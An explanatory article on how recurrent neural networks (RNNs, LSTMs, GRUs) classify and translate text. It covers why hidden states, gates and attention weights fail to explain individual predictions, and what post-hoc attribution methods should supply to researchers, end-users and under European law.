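# Explaining individual predictions of recurrent neural networks: why it is needed and how post-hoc attribution works

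## How recurrent networks classify and translate text

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one element at a time. After each element it updates a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which holds information retained from the words read so far. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described an early and influential version in which the activity of the hidden layer feeds back into the same layer at the next step and so acts as a memory. In the 2010s RNNs became a standard tool for machine translation and for classifying texts, for instance as favourable or unfavourable reviews. The hidden state is a list of unlabelled numbers, often a few hundred, and does not show which words decided the result. Post-hoc attribution methods give each word or phrase a score for its part in a particular prediction by a trained network, without changing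 the network.

Most text processing has since moved to transformers, networks that relate the words of a text to one another directly instead of carrying a state from word to word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) covers transformers in its first volume and leaves recurrent networks to a chapter in the second. In *RNNs and LSTMs*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates, the standard unit of modern systems that still use recurrence. Newer recurrent language models such as Mamba also carry a state from word to word.

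### From words to a hidden state

The network's first layer turns each word into a vector, called its embedding. The layer is a look-up table with one entry per vocabulary word, and training adjusts the entries so that words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Developers often start from a ready-made table. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) used existing vectors of 300 numbers per word for the sentiment classifiers they sought to explain in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*.

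Let $x_t$ be the embedding of the $t$-th word in a text of $T$ words. The plain recurrent network starts from $h_0 = 0$ and computes, for each word in turn,

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + V h_{t-1} + b)$$

The matrix $W$ weights the new word, the matrix $V$ weights the previous hidden state, and $b$ is a constant vector, the bias. The function tanh squeezes every coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. The same $W$, $V$ and $b$ serve at every step, so the network can handle a text of any length. After two words the state is

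$$h_2 = \tanh(W x_2 + V \tanh(W x_1 + b) + b)$$

and after $T$ words the first one sits inside $T$ nested functions.

In principle, then, $h_T$ can hold information from the start of the text, but in practice it mostly reflects recent words. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full", where the network has to remember the plural "flights" until it reaches "were", even though the singular "airline" is closer. Plain recurrent networks learn such links badly because of how training computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of the error with respect to each weight. The error signal has to travel back through all the steps, and each step multiplies it by further factors. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) note in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* that the product usually shrinks towards zero and occasionally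 explodes. A link across thirty words therefore usually contributes far less to the gradient than a link across two.

### Gates in the LSTM and the GRU

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, countered the fading signal with a protected memory and with gates that open and close access to it. On artificial tasks their network, the LSTM, learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. A gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector, coordinate by coordinate, and so decides how much of it passes. The LSTM in common use has three gates and keeps a separate memory, the cell state $c_t$, beside the hidden state. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, write it as follows, with $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate:

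$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)
\end{aligned}
$$

All four lines have the form of the plain network, a weighted sum of the new word and the previous state. The vector $g_t$ is the candidate, the new content that the current word could add. The other three vectors are the gates, and the network uses them to update first the memory and then the hidden state:

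$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The input gate $i_t$ scales the candidate, the forget gate $f_t$ scales the previous cell state, and the sum of these two products is the new cell state. The output gate $o_t$ then sets how much of the new cell state enters the hidden state. The next step's gates and the classifier receive information from the cell state only through this hidden state.

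If one coordinate of the memory is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.1 and the candidate is 0.5, the new value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, about 35% of the original 2 remains after ten steps; at 0.99, about 90% does. Chung and colleagues trace the strength of the LSTM to this addition. A plain network replaces its content at every step, while an LSTM keeps the old content and adds to it. As long as the forget gate stays close to 1, the error signal can travel back through the sum without fading much.

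Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a simpler relative, the gated recurrent unit (GRU). It has two gates and no separate cell state. In the form that Du and colleagues use,

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + V_r h_{t-1} + b_r) \\
u_t &= \sigma(W_u x_t + V_u h_{t-1} + b_u) \\
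g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + r_t \odot (V_g h_{t-1}) + b_g) \\
h_t &= (1 - u_t) \odot g_t + u_t \odot h_{t-1}
\end{aligned}
$$

The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much the previous state contributes to the candidate. When it is near 0, the unit computes the candidate as if the current word were the first of the text. The update gate $u_t$ sets how much of the previous state to keep and how much of the candidate to add. The LSTM uses separate gates for these two choices, but the GRU uses one for both, so a coordinate that keeps 80% of its old value takes in 20% of the candidate. The GRU also has no output gate, so it passes on its whole state.

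Papers disagree on notation here, and the difference matters for anyone who computes attributions. In the equations above a high update gate preserves the old state. Chung and colleagues attach $1 - u_t$ to the old state instead, so that a high gate overwrites it, and a formula carried over from one convention to the other would credit the wrong words. (The reset gate, too, can come before or after the multiplication by $V_g$; in preliminary runs Chung and colleagues found no difference in performance.)

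Gates help most on hard material. Chung and colleagues trained plain, LSTM and GRU networks with roughly equal numbers of weights on music and raw speech. On music, the three performed similarly. On the first of two speech datasets, the average test error (negative log-probability, lower is better) was 6.44 for the plain network, 2.70 for the LSTM and 3.59 for the GRU. On the second, the errors were 7.62, 1.26 and 0.88, so neither gated network was better overall.

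### From the last state to a class

A classifier needs one more layer. A matrix $U$ with one row $U_c$ per class turns the last hidden state into a raw score for each class, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$z_c = U_c h_T, \qquad p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

The logit is a plain weighted sum of the coordinates of $h_T$. The probability of a class depends on the logits of all the other classes as well. With only two classes, positive and negative, the formula reduces to

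$$p_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(z_{\text{pos}} - z_{\text{neg}}))}$$

so only the margin between the two logits counts. A word that raises both by the same amount has a positive score for each class and no effect on the verdict. Murdoch and colleagues, when they display their results, accordingly take the difference between a phrase's two scores.

Since the last state favours the end of the text, many classifiers add a second recurrent network with its own weights that reads the words in reverse. Such a bidirectional network has a forward state $\overrightarrow{h}_t$, which covers words 1 to $t$, and a backward state $\overleftarrow{h}_t$, which covers words $T$ down to $t$:

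$$\overrightarrow{h}_t = \text{GRU}(x_t, \overrightarrow{h}_{t-1}), \qquad \overleftarrow{h}_t = \text{GRU}'(x_t, \overleftarrow{h}_{t+1})$$

The classifier concatenates the final hidden states of the forward and backward passes, $\overrightarrow{h}_T$ and $\overleftarrow{h}_1$. The forward pass ends at the last word and the backward pass at the first, so each state depends on the whole text. Because the output layer is linear, the logit is exactly the sum of a forward part and a backward part, $z_c = \overrightarrow{U}_c \overrightarrow{h}_T + \overleftarrow{U}_c \overleftarrow{h}_1$.

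### Translation, one word at a time

A translation has its own length and word order, so a single output layer at the end can't produce it. Cho and colleagues used two recurrent networks. An encoder reads the source sentence and ends with a summary vector, and a decoder produces the target sentence from that vector. The vector is the same size whether the sentence has five words or fifty. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) showed the errors this can cause in long sentences. In one long English sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, such a model translated "based on his status as a health care worker" as "en fonction de son état de santé" (based on his state of health).

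Their remedy, attention, keeps a state for every source word and lets the decoder draw on all of them. The encoder is bidirectional, and the source state $h_j$ joins the forward and backward states at word $j$. Before the decoder produces target word $i$, a small network $a$, trained together with the rest, compares the decoder's previous state $s_{i-1}$ with each source state. A softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights, which sum to 1, and the weighted average of the source states is the context vector $c_i$ (not to be confused with the cell state of an LSTM):

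$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

From the context vector, its own previous state and the embedding of the target word just produced, the decoder computes its new state, and from that a probability for every word in the target vocabulary:

$$s_i = f(s_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, c_i), \qquad p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x) = g(y_{i-1}, s_i, c_i)$$

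Here $f$ is a GRU with an extra term for the context vector, and $g$ ends in a softmax. The probability of the whole translation is the product of these word probabilities, and a search procedure looks for a translation with high probability. When the models were trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the English–French BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 17.82 to 26.75. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ also show how strongly each source state contributed to the average, so they are often proposed as an explanation of the output.

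For attribution, a translation is thus a series of separate classifications. Bahdanau and colleagues used a vocabulary of the 30,000 most frequent words, so their decoder chooses among about 30,000 classes at each step. The inputs to a step include the source sentence and the target words already produced. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the Chinese "zai niuyue", "in New York". When the decoder produces "York", the evidence lies partly in the source word "niuyue" and partly in the English word "New", which it has just produced.

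### Scores for one prediction

Du and colleagues gave three trained sentiment classifiers the sentence "The fight scenes are fun but it grows tedious". The GRU classified it as positive with a probability of 51.6% and the LSTM with 96.2%, while the bidirectional GRU classified it as negative with 62.7%. The positive logit minus the negative logit is therefore about 0.06 for the GRU, 3.23 for the LSTM and −0.52 for the bidirectional GRU. Du and colleagues then scored each word with their method REAT, which splits the final hidden state into one share per word. For the GRU, "fun" and "tedious" received scores of nearly equal size and opposite sign, consistent with a probability close to 50%. For the LSTM, more words counted towards the positive class than against it, and for the bidirectional GRU, more words counted towards the negative class.

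All these scores refer to the positive class, including those for the network that predicted "negative". An attribution measures the evidence for or against one class, called the target class. Whoever requests the explanation chooses this class, which can differ from the one the network predicted. In translation, the target class is a word in the vocabulary.

Many methods aim for a property known as conservation: the scores of all inputs sum to the output that the method explains. For word scores $S(x_t)$ and a logit this reads

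$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} S(x_t) = z_c$$

Ding and colleagues build conservation into their definition of relevance, which requires the shares of all contextual words, source and target, to add up to the value of the hidden unit under study. Conservation fixes only the total, not how it is divided among the words, so a method that assigned the entire logit to "The" and zero to every other word would satisfy it.

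Whether the division is right depends on its faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Suppose all three classifiers were given the same explanation, with +1 for "fun", −1 for "tedious" and 0 for the other words. Most readers would accept it each time because they would weigh the sentence that way themselves. But the margins of the three networks differ by more than three logit points, so one set of scores cannot be correct about how much each word counted in all of them. Conversely, if a network had learned to react to the word "fight", a faithful explanation would have to point to "fight", however odd that looked. Du and colleagues note that when an explanation looks strange, the fault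 may lie with the network or with the attribution method, and nobody can tell which without some assurance of faithfulness.

An attribution explains one prediction on one text rather than describing the whole model. Du and colleagues trained an LSTM, a GRU and a bidirectional GRU that correctly classified 80.4%, 81.9% and 80.9% of the test texts in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of movie reviews. These accuracies are similar, but they don't show that the models could disagree about the fight scenes or which words would cause the disagreement. Studying a network's inner parts can also leave a prediction unexplained. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish their work from research that tracks gate activations across a text, because it remains unclear how those activations combine into a prediction.

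## Why hidden states, gates and attention weights do not explain a prediction

A linear text classifier needs no separate explanation because it gives each vocabulary word a fixed weight for each class and adds up the weights of the words in the text. If "tedious" has a weight of −1.2 for the positive class, it lowers the positive score by 1.2 in every review. Anyone who has a trained recurrent network can also print every gate and hidden state for a given text, but none of those numbers corresponds to a single word as a linear classifier's weights do.

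### How words mix inside the network

The logit is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the last hidden state, so each coordinate's contribution can be computed exactly. These contributions do not isolate the effect of individual words, because each coordinate depends on all the words and each word generally affects all the coordinates. Training minimises classification error, which does not require separate coordinates for negation and praise. The numbering of the coordinates is also arbitrary, since swapping two of them along with all their weights leaves the predictions unchanged.

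Gates make the effect of a word depend on its neighbours. After two words, the memory of an LSTM is

$$c_2 = i_2 \odot g_2 + f_2 \odot i_1 \odot g_1$$

Both terms depend on both words. In the first term, the network computes $i_2$ and $g_2$ from word 2 and the state $h_1$, which depends on word 1. In the second, the forget gate $f_2$, which scales what remains of word 1, depends on word 2. Suppose that in one coordinate the word "fun" produces a candidate value of 0.8. With an input gate of 0.9, the memory gains 0.72. If different earlier words lower the gate to 0.1, the memory gains only 0.08. Those words may also change the candidate value, even its sign, so "fun" has no fixed effect. It is also unclear which words should get credit for the 0.72, because it required both the word that supplied the content and the words that opened the gate.

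A recurrent network's prediction can also depend on word order. "It was good, not bad" and "It was bad, not good" contain the same words, so a linear classifier gives them the same score. A recurrent network can tell them apart because its state at each word depends on the words before it. In "I do not dislike cabin cruisers", both "not" and "dislike" would typically have negative weights in a linear sentiment classifier, and their sum would be even more negative, although the writer is denying a dislike. A network that gets this sentence right relies on how the words combine, which a fixed score for each word can't represent.

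The first of thirty words also has to pass through 29 further updates before it reaches the output layer. Each update rescales and mixes what came before, so no single weight connects that word with the result. In a plain network its influence usually fades, but gated networks can preserve it, so the last few words may not have determined the prediction. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, compared how well an LSTM and a statistical model that used only the previous 20 characters predicted the next character in Linux source code. A closing brace in this code may match an opening brace hundreds of characters earlier. When the braces were at most 20 characters apart, the LSTM was only slightly better at predicting the closing brace. Its advantage grew up to a distance of about 60 characters and then slowly shrank.

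### From phrase rules to vectors

Machine translation systems became harder to read when neural networks replaced phrase-based systems. A phrase-based system learned a table of phrase pairs from translated texts, with a probability for each pair. To translate a sentence, it split the sentence into phrases, replaced each with an entry from the table and put the results in order. The record of these steps, called the derivation, consists of words. If the system rendered "zai niuyue" as "in York", a developer could look up the phrase pair it had used, check its probability and find the training sentences the pair came from.

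The choice between derivations was open to inspection as well. A typical system scored each derivation $d$ with a weighted sum,

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_m \lambda_m \phi_m(d)$$

where the features $\phi_m$ measured such things as the probability of the phrase pairs and the fluency of the English, and the weights $\lambda_m$ set their importance. A developer could therefore see that a bad translation had won because, for example, its fluency score outweighed a poor phrase pair. With many interacting features and a vast number of possible derivations this was rarely easy, but each step had a meaning that a person could check.

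Cho and colleagues used their encoder–decoder to score phrase pairs inside a statistical translation system. The network's scores were opaque, but each was only one feature in a readable derivation, which a fully neural system lacks. Ding and colleagues motivate their work by noting that the rules of a statistical system refer to units of language, while all the intermediate results of a neural system are real-valued vectors and matrices. When a neural system writes "York" without "New", the error can't be traced to a faulty entry in a phrase table.

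### Reading single units

Some coordinates might still have a readable role, even if training does not require it. Karpathy and colleagues looked for them in LSTMs trained to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) or the Linux source code (about 6.2 million). They coloured each character by the value of one memory cell at that point and looked for patterns.

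One cell counted line length. Its value started high after each line break and fell with every character, which is useful in a text whose lines break about every 70 characters. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the brackets after an "if" in program code, and another cell's value rose with indentation depth. The quotation cell kept track over a passage of about 230 characters, although training sent error signals back at most 100 steps. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the network learned the pattern on shorter quotations and then applied it to longer ones.

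The paper shows selected examples of interpretable cells without counting them. Karpathy informally estimated that they made up about 5% of cells, so most of what the hidden state contains remains unexplained. The cells with a clear role track the layout of a text, which helps to predict a bracket but does little to explain why a model classified a review as favourable.

Finding a readable cell also does not show that the cell causes an output. The coloured texts show that a cell's value correlates with being inside a quotation. To test whether a prediction depends on the cell, researchers would have to change its value and observe the output, and the paper reports no such experiment. At any given step, the output gate may block the cell, and its content then has no influence on that step's prediction.

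Gate values are no easier to use as explanations. Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each gate was nearly closed (below 0.1) or nearly open (above 0.9). Several forget gates were nearly open almost all the time, so their cells could hold information for very long periods. No output gate was consistently open or consistently closed. These figures describe a cell's behavior over a whole test set. For one review, a gate value of 0.95 means that 95% of a signal passed through, but does not identify the words the signal came from.

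### What an attention weight leaves out

Attention looks more promising because it provides one number per position. A recurrent classifier with attention replaces the last state with a weighted average of the states at all positions. If the output layer is linear, the logit splits accordingly:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad z_c = U_c h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t \, (U_c h_t)$$

Researchers often display the weights $\alpha_t$ as a heat map, a copy of the text in which darker shading marks words with higher weights.

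Position $t$ adds $\alpha_t (U_c h_t)$ to the logit of class $c$, but the heat map shows only $\alpha_t$, which can't be negative and is the same for every class. The sign and the dependence on class come from $U_c h_t$. Suppose "tedious" has an attention weight of 0.6, and $U_c h_t$ is −2 for the positive class and +2 for the negative class. The position then adds −1.2 to the positive logit and +1.2 to the negative one, but its shading is the same for both. In the sentence about the fight scenes, a heat map could shade both "fun" and "tedious" without showing that they have opposite effects on the prediction. A position with a smaller weight can also contribute more. With a weight of 0.1 and $U_c h_t = 15$, a position adds 1.5 to the logit, a larger change than the 1.2 from "tedious".

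The heat map has another gap. It prints the weight $\alpha_t$ on word $t$, but the weight applies to the state $h_t$, which in a bidirectional network depends on the entire text. (In translation, attention covers only the source side, so it omits the target words already produced and can miss the cause of an error.)

### Do high weights mark the important words?

A weight without a sign could still be useful if high weights reliably marked the words that mattered to the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on bidirectional LSTMs with attention. In seven binary classification tasks, the network had to classify the sentiment of movie reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST, and the longer IMDb reviews), recognise tweets about adverse drug reactions, tell apart the news topics in each of two pairs, and identify diabetes or the type of anemia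 from hospital discharge summaries. The other tasks were question answering and inference between two sentences.

For each text, they ranked the words by attention and compared this ranking with two others. One used the gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in a word's input. The other, leave-one-out, used the change in the output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the classification tasks, the average τ between attention and the other rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out.

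Low agreement does not show which ranking is wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither alternative is a ground truth, and that many irrelevant words could lower τ by adding noise. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients on the same tasks rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Replacing the LSTM is unlikely to have removed noise from irrelevant words. They suspect that the mixing of words in the recurrent states causes the low agreement, which fits the results well.

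In other experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative review, the network put much of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same probability. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that share no positions. Many texts came close to the maximum. The main exception was patients whom the network classified as diabetic. A few telltale words probably determined these classifications, and moving attention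 away from them changed the output.

The formula for the logit helps explain why different attention weights can give the same prediction. If $U_c h_t$ has the same value $z$ at every position, the logit is $\sum_t \alpha_t z = z$ for any weights, because they sum to 1. A recurrent encoder can come close to this by spreading the evidence from one word over the states of many others.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked a less demanding question: whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, ignoring the mixing of words within those states. Their networks classified Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews in five or ten classes. Some networks attended to all the words at once, while hierarchical ones attended first to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences.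 Serrano and Smith set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and ran the output layer again.

In the hierarchical recurrent networks, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random sentence, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights differed by 0.4. In 84% to 90% of the test texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class, although these networks typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. Repetition may be part of the reason, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences.

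Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one by one, in order of importance, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention often beat a random order, but it did worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every network with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking outnumbered those on which it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. Recurrent networks that attended to all the words often kept their predicted class until a large share of several hundred positions had been removed. The class changed much sooner with an encoder that mixes only neighbouring words. It changed sooner still with no encoder, and attention then ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. These results agree with Jain and Wallace's comparison of encoders,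 which used a quite different test.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but rejected the experiments with changed weights. They argued that a trained network's attention weights cannot vary freely, because the network computes them with a component trained together with the rest. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search can adjust 179 weights and has to preserve only one output number, which makes success easy and means it proves little. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false.

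They repeated six of the classification tasks and first fixed all the attention weights at equal values. On the two news tasks, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them). They dropped both tasks because attention weights can't explain much about the decisions of a network that doesn't need attention. They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights were similar across networks on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the rival weights that Jain and Wallace found for that group less remarkable.

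A fairer rival, in their view, is a complete network that produces different weights on all texts. They trained such an adversary $a$ against the original network $b$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how much the predictions of the two networks differ, the second measures how much their attention weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The adversaries' attention weights diverged from those of the original networks by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, out of a possible 0.69. The adversaries still classified as well as the original networks, and their predictions differed by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average. As the divergence grew, predictions changed more than in the text-by-text search, except on SST, where the weights could change with almost no effect on the predictions.

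Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights were meaningful by transferring them to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores for both kinds of classifier, with the adversary at the setting they used for the transfer.

| Classifier and its attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
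| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversarial LSTM, its own weights | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, weights from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

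The simpler classifier did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights are therefore not arbitrary, and they tend to be higher on words that are informative about the class. The adversary's weights were much worse, except on the anemia dataset, where they had stayed closer to the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that such adversarial weights are not equally good explanations.

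But the test measures whether a word is informative about the correct class, not whether the LSTM relied on it. The adversary's scores even support the sceptics. On IMDb, the adversary scored 0.905, while the simpler classifier scored only 0.700 with the same weights, well below its score with equal weights. A recurrent network can therefore classify well while its attention favours unhelpful words, presumably because the hidden states at those words contain information from elsewhere in the text.

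### What the dispute settled

Both sides agree that very different attention weights can accompany nearly the same predictions, at least for LSTMs on some tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore warn against treating a heat map as the one faithful account of a decision. They do not object to using attention to produce plausible explanations, though human judges would then have to assess them. They described the question of whether high weights on certain words actually led a model to its prediction as "largely unanswered".

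Later work showed that whether attention weights reflect importance depends on the task and the network. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that Vashishth and colleagues, in experiments on a range of language tasks, found attention weights that correlated with measures of importance. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) studied tasks in which only a small segment of the input determines the answer. Training sometimes produced networks that were accurate but not interpretable by the paper's criterion. Methods that encourage sparse attention, concentrated on a few positions, reduced this problem.

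Other researchers have tried to repair the weights, as in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). *Order in the Court* (2021) lists further proposals, including extra training objectives for individual words and a correction for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. That correction restores part of the missing factor in the logit formula, but size alone doesn't give the sign of a word's contribution or the class it affects. Better agreement with other measures may not be enough for users either. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether heat maps increased people's trust and reliance, using only tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance. They still concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation.

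Nearly all of this evidence is experimental. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) makes this point about the original dispute, then compares attention with post-hoc methods mathematically. The caution has carried over to newer language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. In the group with the most failures, attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. These averages cover many attention components, so they could hide differences in a few.

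*Order in the Court* recounts that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why researchers should worry about whether attention is faithful when methods that score the inputs directly exist. Such methods can show whether a word counts for or against a particular class. They also work on recurrent networks that have no attention layer, such as the three classifiers that disagreed about the fight scenes.

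## What an explanation of one prediction should supply

Many automated systems need no explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the examples of ad servers and postal code sorting, where mistakes have minor consequences or long experience gives people reason to trust the system. The paper attributes the need for explanations to incompleteness, which means that people want something from a system that nobody has managed to write into its training objective or its tests. For example, developers who train a sentiment classifier to make few errors on labelled reviews may also want it to ignore the nationality of the actors, which test accuracy doesn't measure.

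*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes the same gap and adds that researchers use "interpretability" to mean different things. Some mean transparency, meaning that a person can follow how the model works. Others mean post-hoc explanation, which can give useful information about a prediction without revealing the whole mechanism. Which information is useful depends on who needs the explanation.

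### What researchers need

A researcher often starts from a wrong prediction and wants to know what to change. If the training data contain too few examples of some word, the remedy is more data. If the word's embedding represents the wrong sense, a different embedding may help. If the network fails to combine "not" with the word after it, the architecture may be the problem.

To tell these cases apart, we need signed scores for a chosen class. They show which words pushed the network towards the wrong answer, and how much evidence for the right answer those words outweighed. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heat maps of the same photograph, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost identical, so they can't explain why the network would prefer one class to the other. Researchers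 can check any method for this defect by comparing its scores for two rival classes. Conservation prevents the defect whenever the two logits differ.

Single words are often too small a unit for an explanation. Du and colleagues object that a method can correctly report "dislike" as evidence against the positive class in the sentence about cabin cruisers, yet miss that "not dislike" is evidence for it. A suitable test compares the score of "not dislike" with the scores of "not" and "dislike" in texts where each appears without the other.

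The method also has to take little compute, because finding a pattern requires explaining many predictions. The Yelp test set that Du and colleagues used has 5,492 reviews of up to 40 words. A method that deletes one word at a time and reruns the network needs up to 41 passes per review, or about 225,000 in all. A 40-word text contains 820 different sequences of consecutive words, so deleting each one in turn would take up to about 4.5 million passes for the whole test set. REAT, the method of Du and colleagues, usually needs one pass per text. Running even 4.5 million passes once is manageable for a small network, but researchers repeat such analyses after every change to the model.

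Scores across a whole dataset can reveal a bias in the data that accuracy does not show. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, and test data from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern. But if doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have received less of the care that had kept them alive.

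A faithful attribution for that model would have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk of death, which looks absurd. A researcher who sees this has to decide whether the data are misleading, the model has learned badly from good data, or the attribution is wrong about the model. The last possibility has to be ruled out first, because nobody can diagnose a network using a method that might be wrong. One precaution is to try the method on a system whose workings are already known. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, tested theirs on a pronunciation dictionary, where they could label by hand which letters produce which sounds, before applying it to translation systems.

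### What end-users need

People who receive a prediction, such as a doctor or a loan applicant, want to know whether to rely on it and rarely want to repair the model. Developers often promise that explanations will create trust, a word that Lipton points out has several meanings. If trust means confidence that a model is usually right, its measured accuracy should be enough. Trust could also mean a feeling of ease, which an explanation might produce without helping anyone. A more useful sense depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails only where people also fail, they lose nothing by handing over the decision, but if it fails on cases that people find easy, they have reason to keep checking it.

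An explanation should make users more willing to accept correct predictions and less willing to accept wrong ones. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 reviews right and a user accepts 70% of its predictions, whether right or wrong. The user then accepts 14 of the 20 errors. If persuasive heat maps raise acceptance to 90% for both correct and wrong predictions, the user accepts 18 errors. Researchers who measured only average trust would count this as a success, so they need to record acceptance of correct and wrong predictions separately.

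Users also have limited time. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a patient's bedside, where the explanation must be clear almost at once, with scientific work, where the reader may have hours. Experienced users can also take in larger units of information. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) measure how clearly a brief explanation communicates a prediction. An explainer picks a few words from the text and passes them to a "layperson", either a human or a simple linear classifier, who has to guess what the original classifier predicted. The share of correct guesses, called the communication success rate, measures whether the layperson can work out the prediction, but not whether they can tell if they should believe it.

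Lipton argues that an explanation helps someone challenge a decision only if its claims can be shown to be false and the decision can then be changed. For example, an applicant who is told "Your application shows no work experience after 2019" can respond with a reference from an employer. A heat map with "experience" in dark red gives the applicant little to dispute. Lipton found in 2016 that published work on interpretability had hardly addressed this problem.

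### What the law grants

European law gives some people a right to such an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules could cover a recurrent network that rejects job applications without human involvement, but would not cover one that sorts film reviews.

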